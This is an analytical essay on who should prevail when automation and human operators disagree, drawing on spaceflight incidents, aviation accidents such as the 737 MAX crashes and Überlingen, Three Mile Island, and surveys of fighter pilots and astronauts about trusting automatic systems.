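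The crew member in the constructed case says that she smells nothing. If the gas were ammonia, this would be useful evidence, because people can smell ammonia at concentrations well below dangerous levels. But it would only be evidence about the air she was breathing at that moment. A damaged heat exchanger could let ammonia build up pressure in the water loop and then release it suddenly into the cabin, so controllers were right not to rely on smell.

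A leak on the Russian space station Mir shows why a command may not be enough to close a hatch. On 25 June 1997, a cargo spacecraft that the commander was steering by remote control hit the Spektr module and punctured it. The crew felt the pressure drop and knew which module was leaking because they had seen where the cargo craft struck. They had minutes to seal it, but cables ran through the open hatchway, and the crew had to disconnect or cut them before they could fit a cover over it. A motorized hatch would have jammed on the cables. The crew gave up the module and the electricity from its solar panels, and all three survived.

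Crews farther from Earth will have less help, since near Mars a radio message takes minutes to arrive and much less data can get through. Badger and colleagues name the "time to criticality" as one of the main reasons to give a spacecraft more autonomy. This is the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm if no person intervenes. They therefore call for an onboard manager that can assess the whole vehicle, plan a response and carry it out. Their study concerns a spacecraft that waits in orbit while its crew is on the surface, so sealing a module could not trap anyone. Before the crew came back, the software would need another rule for what to do when someone inside a module objects to sealing it.

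### Aborts and returns

On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 spacecraft with an unmanned target vehicle, the Agena. About half an hour later, the joined vehicles began to roll. Controllers had warned the crew that the Agena might cause trouble, so Scott switched off its control system, and the two men eventually separated from it. The roll then sped up, because one of Gemini's own thrusters was stuck on and the Agena's mass was no longer slowing the rotation. The capsule was soon turning about once a second.

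The astronauts' vision began to blur, and for much of this time they were out of contact with the ground. Armstrong turned off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. Their first diagnosis was wrong but reasonable given the warning, and their recovery was right. No automated system interfered with their commands. A mission rule then required them to land early because they had used fuel reserved for re-entry. The people who wrote the rule had made that decision long before the flight, and Armstrong and Scott followed it.

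In September 1988, Vladimir Lyakhov and Abdul Ahad Mohmand were returning from Mir on Soyuz TM-5 when they had to stop an automatic engine burn meant to bring them back to Earth. They had already discarded the part of the spacecraft with the docking equipment and toilet when the engine failed to fire on time, because a sensor had not confirmed that the spacecraft was correctly oriented. Seven minutes later the sensor confirmed it, and the engine started. Lyakhov shut it off after a few seconds. He was clearly right, since a burn that late would have brought them down roughly 3,000 kilometres from the planned landing site.

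At the next attempt, about three hours later, the computer was using the wrong program and stopped the engine after six seconds. Lyakhov restarted it by hand, and the computer stopped it again after about a minute. Mohmand later said he then noticed that the automatic sequence was still running and would soon discard the section containing the engine. Lyakhov cancelled the sequence. Without the engine, the two men could not have slowed down enough to return. They spent another day in the cramped capsule and landed safely.

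In this case the humans were right about what mattered most, but Lyakhov's manual restart is harder to judge. A partial burn can leave a spacecraft on a path nobody has planned for. After the automatic system failed twice, the crew had time to wait for the ground to work out the cause, and waiting eventually got them home.

A crew on a failing rocket needs to escape immediately. Soyuz MS-10 took off on 11 October 2018 carrying Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague. About two minutes into the flight, one of the four side boosters separated badly and struck the central part of the rocket. The escape system detected the failure and fired motors that pulled the crew's section clear. The men felt a jolt, saw an alarm and reported the booster failure, but they did not need to diagnose anything. They landed by parachute. Investigators traced the failure to a sensor that workers had damaged during assembly.

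In an earlier Soyuz emergency, in September 1983, a rocket caught fire on the launch pad with two cosmonauts aboard. The flames burned through the control cables, and two operators on the ground had to send the escape command by radio, each pressing a button within a few seconds of the other. The capsule left about 20 seconds after the first attempt to trigger the escape, moments before the rocket exploded. Requiring two people to agree makes a needless abort much less likely, but here it helped use up nearly all the available time.

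*Are we making spacecraft too autonomous?* (2020) reports a similar argument from Darrel Raines, a NASA engineer who leads software development for the Orion capsule. He considers autonomy most important when a problem after lift-off may require an abort within seconds, or when the crew might be incapacitated. Automatic action is also easiest to defend in these situations, because a human operator is unlikely to refuse it.

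### A missing inhibit on SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane for short tourist flights to the edge of space. Its tail section rotated upwards to slow it down during the return, a movement called feathering. The pilots had to unlock the tail during the climb, after the aircraft passed 1.4 times the speed of sound. If they unlocked it too late, they had to abandon the climb.

On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail at about 0.8 times the speed of sound. At that speed the air pushed on the tail harder than its actuators could resist. The tail rotated without a command, and the aircraft broke up within seconds. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived with serious injuries.

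No machine was checking the action here, so there was no dispute between human and machine. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had failed to protect against a single human error destroying the vehicle. Its engineers had assumed that trained pilots would perform the step correctly. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reports that NASA's crewed spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action without a catastrophe, but SpaceShipTwo was a private vehicle and did not have to meet that requirement.

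An inhibit would have been easy to justify. Like the Shuttle's hatch, the tail lock had a period when releasing it could never be right, and a speed reading was enough to identify that period. The inhibit would not have depended on detecting whether Alsbury was confused, hurried or unused to the vibration of powered flight. But it could also have been dangerous, because a bad speed reading could have kept it engaged and prevented the pilots from feathering the tail for the descent. A sensible design would use independent speed sensors and give the pilots a slower, deliberate way to override the inhibit once the rocket had stopped. The operator, Virgin Galactic, added an inhibit to its next vehicle.

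### Starliner and Orion

Boeing's Starliner capsule provides evidence for both sides. On its first test flight, an uncrewed one in December 2019, a timer error made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it never reached the space station. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said it might well have got there with an astronaut on board. Engineers later found another software error that could have destroyed the spacecraft. *Are we making spacecraft too autonomous?* holds that a crew could easily have overridden that error too. This seems optimistic, because a crew can only override an error that it notices in time.

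Starliner's first crew flew in June 2024. The commander was Butch Wilmore, who had commanded the station's crew during the ammonia alarm, and the pilot was Suni Williams. As they approached the station, the software switched off five of the 28 small thrusters on the service module because they were producing too little thrust. For a time, Starliner could not fully control its movement. Under the flight rules, the crew were supposed to back away, but Wilmore later said he was not sure they could have returned to Earth safely in that condition.

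Controllers asked him to take his hands off the controls while they reset the thrusters from the ground. Four of the five eventually worked again, and the automatic system completed the docking. NASA published its investigation findings in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody had been hurt.

The software's information was better here than on STS-51-F, because the thrusters really were weak. Engineers later concluded that heat had probably deformed seals and restricted the flow of propellant. Turning the thrusters back on was still right, since a weak thruster is far better than none when a capsule is drifting near a space station. In both cases the fault protection treated each component separately and switched off parts that the crew needed. Neither crew found the remedy alone. Teams on the ground had more data and more people,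 and their radio messages took only about a second to arrive.

After weeks of tests, NASA decided not to bring Wilmore and Williams home in Starliner. The spacecraft landed safely without them in September 2024, under automatic control. The safe landing does not make NASA's decision wrong, just as finding clean air did not make the 2015 evacuation wrong.

Orion, which NASA built for flights to the Moon, will more often be beyond such quick help. Slides from 2011 on its design describe a backup flight control system with different hardware and software from the main one. They also describe plans for a manual emergency return, in which the crew could control the capsule's roll and fire the explosive devices needed for landing. According to Raines and his colleague Nathan Uitenbroek, critical functions such as releasing the parachutes also have an automatic layer that bypasses the software entirely.

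SpaceX's Crew Dragon gives its crew less independence. Astronauts can start an abort and override the software in some situations, but their touch screens run through the spacecraft's software, so they cannot bypass it completely. This is an advantage when the crew gives a bad command, but the crew may have no way to overrule the software if it fails.

In April 2026, Artemis II carried Orion's first crew. While still in Earth orbit, the astronauts flew the capsule by hand near the spent upper stage of their rocket. This showed that people can steer Orion precisely when everything is working and they have plenty of time, but it did not test whether they could take over from a computer that was doing something wrong.

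The flight tested the abort system even less, because the crew never needed it. The best evidence for Orion's launch escape motors is still a July 2019 test without a crew, in which the motors pulled a capsule away from a booster in mid-flight. An abort is much slower once Orion has left for the Moon. Artemis II followed a path that would swing it around the Moon and back to Earth without another large engine burn, a trip of several days. If the crew refused an abort that the computer recommended, they would usually have hours to decide, so there is little reason to let the computer override them.

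### How much rare cases can prove

The Soviet space programme twice changed its rules on who should steer a docking, each time after a single failure. Gerovitch describes the flights:

| Flight | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, 1968 | The cosmonaut steered by hand and misread the target's indicators | No docking |
| Soyuz 4 and 5, 1969 | A cosmonaut who had done 800 simulated dockings steered by hand | Docked |
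| Soyuz 7 and 8, 1969 | The automatic approach failed, and the ships drifted apart while the crew waited for permission to steer | No docking |
| Soyuz 15, 1974 | The automatic system misjudged the distance and sped up, twice | No docking |
| Soyuz 25, 1977 | The crew steered by hand and did not recognize the docking port from an unfamiliar angle | No docking |

After Soyuz 15, cosmonauts became responsible for steering the last 200 to 300 metres of the approach. Soyuz 25 then failed under manual control, and the programme made automatic docking the norm again, with the crew as a backup. The two failures revealed specific weaknesses worth fixing whichever method was used, such as a simulator that had never shown the station from the angle the crew saw, but neither showed which method was more reliable.

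Official findings about who was right also need some caution. After Soyuz 15, a Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo in less than a year, and the Americans were worried about the Soviet system. Gerovitch reports that officials blamed the crew for not shutting the automatic system down, although nobody had trained them for that fault. The Voskhod 2 investigators criticized both the spacecraft's design and the crew, then dropped one criticism in exchange for dropping the other.

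In four of the cases above (Voskhod 2, STS-51-F, Soyuz TM-5 and Starliner), people stopped or reversed an automatic action in flight and were right, or at least did no harm. This is weak evidence that such interventions are usually right. Even if the cases were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They are far from a random sample, because nobody writes up the times when a controller considered inhibiting a limit and sensibly left it alone.

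A single good case can still disprove a general claim. STS-51-F shows that a machine with a fixed limit can be wrong in a way that people recognize within seconds, and SpaceShipTwo shows that a trained test pilot can make a fatal mistake that a simple inhibit would have stopped. These cases also show designers what to look for, such as a limit that ignores how many engines are left.

But none of these cases involves a crew member with impaired judgement who clearly refused a machine's action, which is the situation in the landing case. Vostok's designers and two Shuttle commanders prepared for something similar, but it never happened. Evidence about operators who were confused, short of oxygen or intent on causing harm has to come from aviation, which has had far more flights and accidents.

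## Aviation and nuclear accidents: machines overriding people and people overriding machines

### When the machine was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. As Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains, Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors at such angles. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it repeated the same cycle:

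1. If the sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. This pushed the nose down.
2. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control column, which moves the same stabilizer, MCAS stopped.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed too high an angle.

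MCAS could repeat this cycle any number of times. The stabilizer's nose-down range was just under 5 degrees, so two uncountered activations could use up nearly all of it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed that cut-out for MCAS because a pilot close to a stall might also be pulling back. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to flip two switches between the seats to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. They then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

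On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), this sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, whose existence Boeing had not disclosed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. Extending the flaps again happened to stop it, but it resumed when the crew retracted them. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switch. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts, and the aircraft dived into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* states that Indonesian investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

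The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, the aircraft's left-hand sensor gave a false reading just after take-off, and MCAS began commanding the nose down. After the second command, the crew flipped the cut-out switches, so the third command had no effect. But the engines were still at take-off power, and as the aircraft sped up, the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too stiff to turn. After about two and a half minutes, the crew apparently reconnected the motor and trimmed the nose up briefly. MCAS then pushed the nose down a fourth time, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

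Pilots could in principle always override MCAS, but doing so required them to diagnose the fault correctly amid several misleading warnings and, at high speed, took more strength than the Ethiopian crew had. A designer who considers a system easy to override should test it with crews who do not expect the fault, in the worst conditions in which they might have to override it.

Investigators disagreed on how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report of December 2022 concentrated on MCAS. The US and French investigators accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the speed and the emergency procedures. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash and the conclusion that Boeing's part alone would not have caused it.

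The threshold from the formal models shows what was wrong with the design. MCAS mainly made the aircraft feel familiar to its pilots, so failing to act would usually have done little harm, while acting wrongly near the ground could kill everyone on board. If, with invented numbers, a wrong activation does 100 units of harm and a missed one does 1, MCAS should act only when the chance of a dangerously high angle of attack is above 99 per cent. A single vane cannot give that much certainty, because it can break, bend or be badly adjusted in the workshop.

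Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. One broken sensor now disables MCAS, which is a sensible trade-off because the aircraft can usually do without it.

In a much earlier accident, an automatic system increased engine power after the captain had reduced it. On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines, which began to surge as the airflow through them broke down in a series of bangs. Reducing power can stop a surge, and the captain reduced it slightly on the right engine, but a function called automatic thrust restoration increased it again. Both engines failed little more than a minute into the flight, and the captain glided the aircraft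 into a field near the village of Gottröra. The aircraft broke into three pieces, but all 129 people on board survived.

The manufacturer had designed thrust restoration for a different emergency. After take-off, pilots often reduce power to limit noise, and if one engine then fails, they need full power from the other at once. The function responds to a difference between the engines, which damaged engines can also produce. The Swedish investigators found that nobody at the airline knew about the function. They blamed the airline's de-icing routines first, and added that it had not trained its pilots to recognize and stop a surge. The engines might still have failed without the automatic increase, since the captain's own reduction was small.

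The pilots at Gottröra and on Lion Air 610 were working against functions they had never heard of. A crew in that position cannot judge whether to trust the machine, because they notice only that the aircraft keeps undoing what they do. The crew member in the module at least knows which program is about to close the hatch and which sensor triggered it.

### When the people were wrong

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

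After about two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency cooling pumps automatically. The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Its water level was rising, and they had been trained never to let it fill, because they could then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water, but it was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing what remained up into the tank.

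About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators switched one off and reduced the other's flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Roughly half of the reactor core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

This case is hard to reconcile with the argument that operators should prevail because they may know more than the machine. The pumps' controls followed one crude rule, which was to start the pumps when the pressure was low. The operators had far more information, including many alarms, and concluded plausibly but wrongly that the system had too much water. Asking why the pressure was low might have exposed the mistake, because too much water should have made it high. If a system required operators to explain the reading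 that triggered its action before they could cancel that action, it would not need to judge their state of mind.

A stronger design would have kept the pumps running, even against the operators' commands, until temperature and pressure showed that the water was well below its boiling point. Overfilling could have damaged the system, but much less seriously than a melted core. More than two hours passed before somebody closed a second valve and stopped the leak, so the design would have needed to delay the operators only long enough for someone new to look at the readings.

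On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a crisis that lasted less than a minute. They had been approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft by radio and gives crews instructions for avoiding them. The two crews receive opposite instructions, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. These instructions are only advisory, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

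| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collided while both were descending |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction instead. The controller was working alone, had noticed the conflict late and did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

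Following TCAS would have worked better because it coordinates the two aircraft. If only one crew obeys, the other can fly into the space that TCAS has sent the first one towards. Disobeying can therefore be worse than having no TCAS at all. Similarly, if a space station's sealing program has directed the rest of the crew away from one module, someone who reopens a hatch on her own initiative may undo a plan that others are already relying on, even if her choice would have been reasonable if she were alone on the station.

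The German investigators found that the rules and manuals of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether to follow TCAS or the controller, so carelessness alone does not explain the Tupolev crew's decision. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Airbus also offers an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre itself, which removes most of the delay, and the pilot can still disconnect it.

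The automatic systems at Three Mile Island and Überlingen correctly detected narrow conditions that they could measure directly, low pressure in the first case and an impending collision between two aircraft in the second. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it relied on one bad sensor. The quality of the evidence on each side is therefore more useful to a designer than the size of the disagreement. An operator may well be right to dispute a single reading, but needs a very good explanation for disputing a physical fact that several instruments confirm.

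### When nothing could take over

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurization control set to manual. A maintenance crew had left it there after a test, and the pilots missed it in their checks, so the cabin did not pressurize properly during the climb. A warning horn sounded at about 12,000 feet. The same horn sounds on the ground when an aircraft is not ready for take-off, and the Greek investigators concluded that the pilots had mistaken the pressurization warning for the take-off warning.

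The pilots kept climbing on autopilot and radioed their company about the horn and a cooling problem. An engineer on the ground asked the captain whether the pressurization panel was set to automatic. The captain responded by asking where the equipment cooling circuit breakers were. The last radio contact came about eight minutes after the horn, at nearly 29,000 feet. The autopilot then flew the aircraft to Athens as programmed and circled until the fuel ran out. A flight attendant who still had oxygen reached the controls too late to save the aircraft, and all 121 people on board died.

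For several minutes, the Helios flight was close to the constructed landing case. The captain was awake, talking and busy with another problem, and he did not take in the one question that could have saved the flight. A system that checked only for activity would have counted him as fit. The King Air's pressure trigger, which works above 20,000 feet, would have done better. The Helios aircraft was climbing at about 2,100 feet a minute, so it would have passed that height about four minutes before the last radio contact. The pilots had misunderstood everything else and might have cancelled the automatic descent, but it would also have been a strong hint about what was wrong.

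On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out. Lubitz set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the aircraft descended smoothly for about ten minutes until it hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within a safe range of speeds and angles, did not intervene because the aircraft never left that range. The ground-proximity system sounded its warnings but could not take control of the aircraft.

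The autopilot accepted a target far below the terrain because nobody had designed it to reject such targets. Adding that check would take little work and would catch typing errors, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Lubitz, who could have disconnected the autopilot and flown the plane down by hand.

The locked cockpit door failed to protect the aircraft when the danger was already inside the cockpit. Enikos, in *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου*, relays a Guardian report that mentions a Lufthansa flight in 2024 whose co-pilot fainted while the captain was in the toilet. The aircraft flew for ten minutes with nobody at the controls before the captain got in with an emergency code. A conscious pilot who wanted to keep him out could have blocked the code, as Lubitz was able to.

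On 30 September 2026, a Flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv, in what Reuters described as an alleged attempt to crash the aircraft. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. ABP Live's *‘We Saw Blood’* (2026) cites flight-tracking data showing a drop of nearly 14,000 feet. At either rate, an aircraft at 35,000 feet would reach the ground in little more than a minute.

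WAM's *UAE Attorney-General announces updates on investigation into the flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. A pilot who was on board for the return flight saw the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing, got in with the access code, and restrained the co-pilot with help from a crew member and passengers. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed in Saudi Arabia. The Korea Times' *Flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Tel Aviv airport* (2026) gives more credit to the wounded captain, who opened the door. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' findings, but in both accounts people rather than automation saved the flight.

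The rescue depended on luck, because few flights carry two spare pilots. It also depended on the rescuers being able to use the controls. A system that locked out the attacker would have had to give those two pilots control or land the aircraft itself.

### An autopilot that pilots cannot switch off

Boeing patented such a system in 2006. According to Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights*, it would detect a security breach, cut the pilots off from the controls and hand the aircraft to a qualified pilot on the ground over an encrypted satellite link. The patent also describes a button for the crew and a sensor that reacts to force against the cockpit door. Once the system started, nobody on board would be able to stop it or cut its power.

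The argument for taking control away from the pilots is strongest against hijackers who break in. If the pilots cannot steer, there is no point in threatening them, and hijackers who know this may not try. The patent's door sensor also suits that kind of attack, but it suits the Flydubai attack very badly because the attacker was already inside and the people trying to get in were the rescuers.

No airline uses the system. Some of the objections are about who would control it:

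- Hijackers could threaten the passengers to put pressure on the people on the ground, or attack the ground station instead.
- Someone who broke into the link could take over an aircraft whose pilots had no way to take it back. The same flaw might exist in every aircraft of that type.
- An employee on the ground could be as dangerous as a rogue pilot, and could reach more than one aircraft.

The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar's heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* identifies the political difficulty as who would hold the key, a question no regulator has been willing to answer. Requiring two ground stations to agree would make misuse harder but would also use up time that a diving aircraft may not have.

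The other objection to a system that nobody can power off is that it may develop an ordinary fault. Pilots sometimes have to cut the power to equipment that is smoking or malfunctioning. MCAS had cut-out switches, and without them even a crew that correctly diagnosed the bad sensor could have done nothing about it.

Deliberate crashes are also so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one airline flight in 100 million has a pilot who means to crash it, and that the system stops every such pilot but also takes over wrongly on one flight in a million. In 100 million flights, it would take over about 101 times, 100 of them wrongly. The system would still save lives if fewer than 1 in 100 wrong takeovers ended in a crash. That may be achievable for an aircraft that can land itself in good weather. Today's airliners still need the crew to choose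 the airport, set up the approach, and lower the flaps and landing gear, even for an automatic landing.

Other designs take less control and do not need a link to the ground. After the attacks of September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed "soft walls" around places such as city centres. As an aircraft approached a wall, its computers would add a turn away from it to whatever the pilot commanded. The turn would grow stronger until the pilot could not overcome it even with full opposite control. Away from the walls, the pilot would fly normally. Despite the name, this is hard protection at the boundary, and it depends on accurate position data and an uncorrupted map.

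Designers could also fit airliners with automatic ground avoidance that the pilot cannot cancel. It would work without detecting the pilot's intentions, and it might well have saved the Germanwings flight, which flew into a mountain nowhere near a runway. The Flydubai co-pilot's alleged target, an airport passenger terminal, was much harder to protect because an aircraft about to land there and one about to hit the terminal follow almost the same path until the last few seconds.

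Honest pilots sometimes need to land away from a runway. At Gottröra, both engines had failed and the captain chose to land in a field. A system that pulled up whenever it detected ground without a runway would have raised the nose of the gliding aircraft and might have stalled it. The system could be designed to switch off when both engines fail, but a pilot who wanted to crash could then shut them down to disable it. Such a pilot could exploit any exception made for real emergencies, so a designer has to decide how many exceptions to allow.

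Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Russian agency ПРАЙМ reports in *WSJ* (2026) that Boeing has a more modest plan, which would add safeguards against accidental and deliberate crashes but leave pilots the final say. Such safeguards could catch mistakes and slow down an attacker while other people try to get through the cockpit door. They cannot stop a determined pilot who is alone and has time. Payne and Plucinska quote airline executives who conceded that it is hard to guard against a rogue pilot.

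### Accidents that did not happen

Investigators study failures, so bad decisions are far more common in their reports than in normal operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews refuse a machine's advice 10,000 times and are right 9,900 times. Ten of the 100 wrong refusals lead to a crash, and so does one of the right ones, for unrelated reasons. Investigators would then study 11 crashes and find that the crew was wrong to refuse in 10 of them, or 91 per cent, even though crews were right in 99 per cent of all refusals.

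The reports also make automation look worse than it is, because nobody opens an investigation when automation quietly saves a flight. Counting the cases in this section therefore cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes.

Three of the accidents had a forerunner that ended safely:

| Accident | Earlier event | What became of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve also stuck open and operators also cut the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. | An engineer urged the reactor's maker to send out clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island in time. |
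| Überlingen, 2002 | Over Japan in 2001, a captain followed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb. Two airliners nearly collided. | The international rules became clear only after Überlingen. |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS pushed the nose down because of the same sensor. The crew used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. | The crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. |

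The most striking earlier incident is the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed. Its crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, worked out how to override an automated system that was wrong, and landed safely. Hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of this if the next flight had not crashed. In the module case, a report on last week's false alarm would help the crew member more now than any new rule about who may overrule whom.

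These forerunners are also a selected sample. Investigators looked for them because people had died, and there may be many similar events that no accident followed. A near miss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a disaster is coming.

Routine data, where available, give a fairer picture. On short and medium flights, TCAS tells a crew to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed about once in 1,000 flying hours. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, reported in 2017 that pilots followed these instructions inaccurately in about a quarter of cases. An airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could therefore expect about 300 instructions a year and around 75 inaccurate responses, nearly all of them harmless. Collisions are too rare to provide this estimate. However, an inaccurate response can be harmless because the margins are wide, and "inaccurate" covers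 both climbing slightly too slowly and going the wrong way.

It is unclear whether pilots who crash deliberately have killed more people than terrorists have. Enikos quotes Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist, who says that pilot suicide has cost more lives on commercial aircraft than terrorism since September 2001. His claim depends on counting disasters whose causes remain unproven. Germanwings 9525 and a Mozambican flight in 2013, which investigators also attributed to a pilot, killed 183 people in total, while a bomb on a Russian airliner over Egypt in 2015 killed 224. Deaths from terrorism may also be low partly because locked cockpit doors deter hijackers, and there is no record of the attacks they deterred. Anyone who wants to loosen the locks, or to add an autopilot that the cockpit can't override, has to guess how many such attacks there would have been.

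## What pilots, space crews and passengers say

An override system prevents accidents only if people leave it switched on and are willing to travel with it. Researchers, banks and trade groups have asked pilots, astronauts and passengers what they would accept. It is less clear whether their acceptance makes it permissible for a machine to override someone else in a similar position.

### Fighter pilots

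The best surveys are about Auto-GCAS, which pulls a fighter up just before it would hit the ground, because the pilots surveyed were already flying with the system. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) describes fierce resistance from pilots before Auto-GCAS entered service. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air University that the system takes full control of the aircraft, "which initially pilots did not really like".

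Lyons and his colleagues followed F-16 pilots' opinions from 2015 to 2018. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base announced visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, as well as a large survey. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, describe the first year's interviews. They asked how pilots had formed their opinions, how well they understood the system and what stories they had heard about it. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes all three years:

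| Year | Survey answers | Interviews | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it off, and some turned it off for formation flights. But pilots liked the chevrons, marks on the display that show when a recovery is getting close, because they made the system predictable. Pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to report using it.

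Trust then rose as the system saved people. Lyons calls the video of an unconscious student's rescue the tipping point. Pilots also practised a version of the recovery that they start themselves, so they learned how the manoeuvre felt before the system took control to perform it.

The longest-lasting complaint was about needless activations. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) had found that test pilots' trust depended on keeping such activations rare. In the second year, operational pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of needless activation, and by the third a fix was on its way. Lyons adds that by then the pilots could understand and predict the problem and had some power to direct the system.

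Lyons describes trust in words and gives no scores. The number of survey answers also fell by nearly half, which could make trust appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 71 of the first 142 pilots trusted the system highly. If all 71 answered again in the third year but only six of the others did, the share of answers showing high trust would rise from 50 to 92 per cent. Dropouts probably don't explain the whole rise, because by the third year the system was part of pilot training and pilots were using the chevrons when they practised attacking ground targets. The laboratory had also helped to develop the system and used the early answers to improve it, so the later pilots were judging a somewhat different system.

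The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, between 26 and 35 of the pilots in the third year had experienced one, depending on whether the rate comes from the survey or the interviews. The makers credit the system with only about a dozen saves in its whole time in service. Unless the pilots were counting practice runs, most of their recoveries were not confirmed saves, and they trusted the system anyway. This suggests that a needless pull-up does a fighter pilot fairly little harm. That helps in estimating the harm of a wrong override in a fighter, but not the harm of needlessly closing a hatch.

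### Astronauts

For the doctoral thesis *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed people in NASA's astronaut office and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people who received the questionnaire in the summer of 2025, 27 began it and 25 finished. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

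The questionnaire described four situations of increasing severity:

- Running the life-support system and rationing food and water.
- Routine checks of fuel, course and equipment.
- A failed carbon dioxide scrubber with a working backup.
- A hole in the hull, with air escaping quickly.

For each one, respondents chose how much the AI should do and how reliable and explainable it had to be. The most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Respondents wanted the AI to be more reliable in more severe situations, and in one case 92 per cent wanted it to be free of errors at least 99 per cent of the time. Up to 84 per cent wanted it to explain its decisions fully. Nearly all thought that a human should always be able to override the AI, and most were uncomfortable with it making critical decisions without a human. They accepted more risk in scientific experiments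 than in life support, navigation or emergency response.

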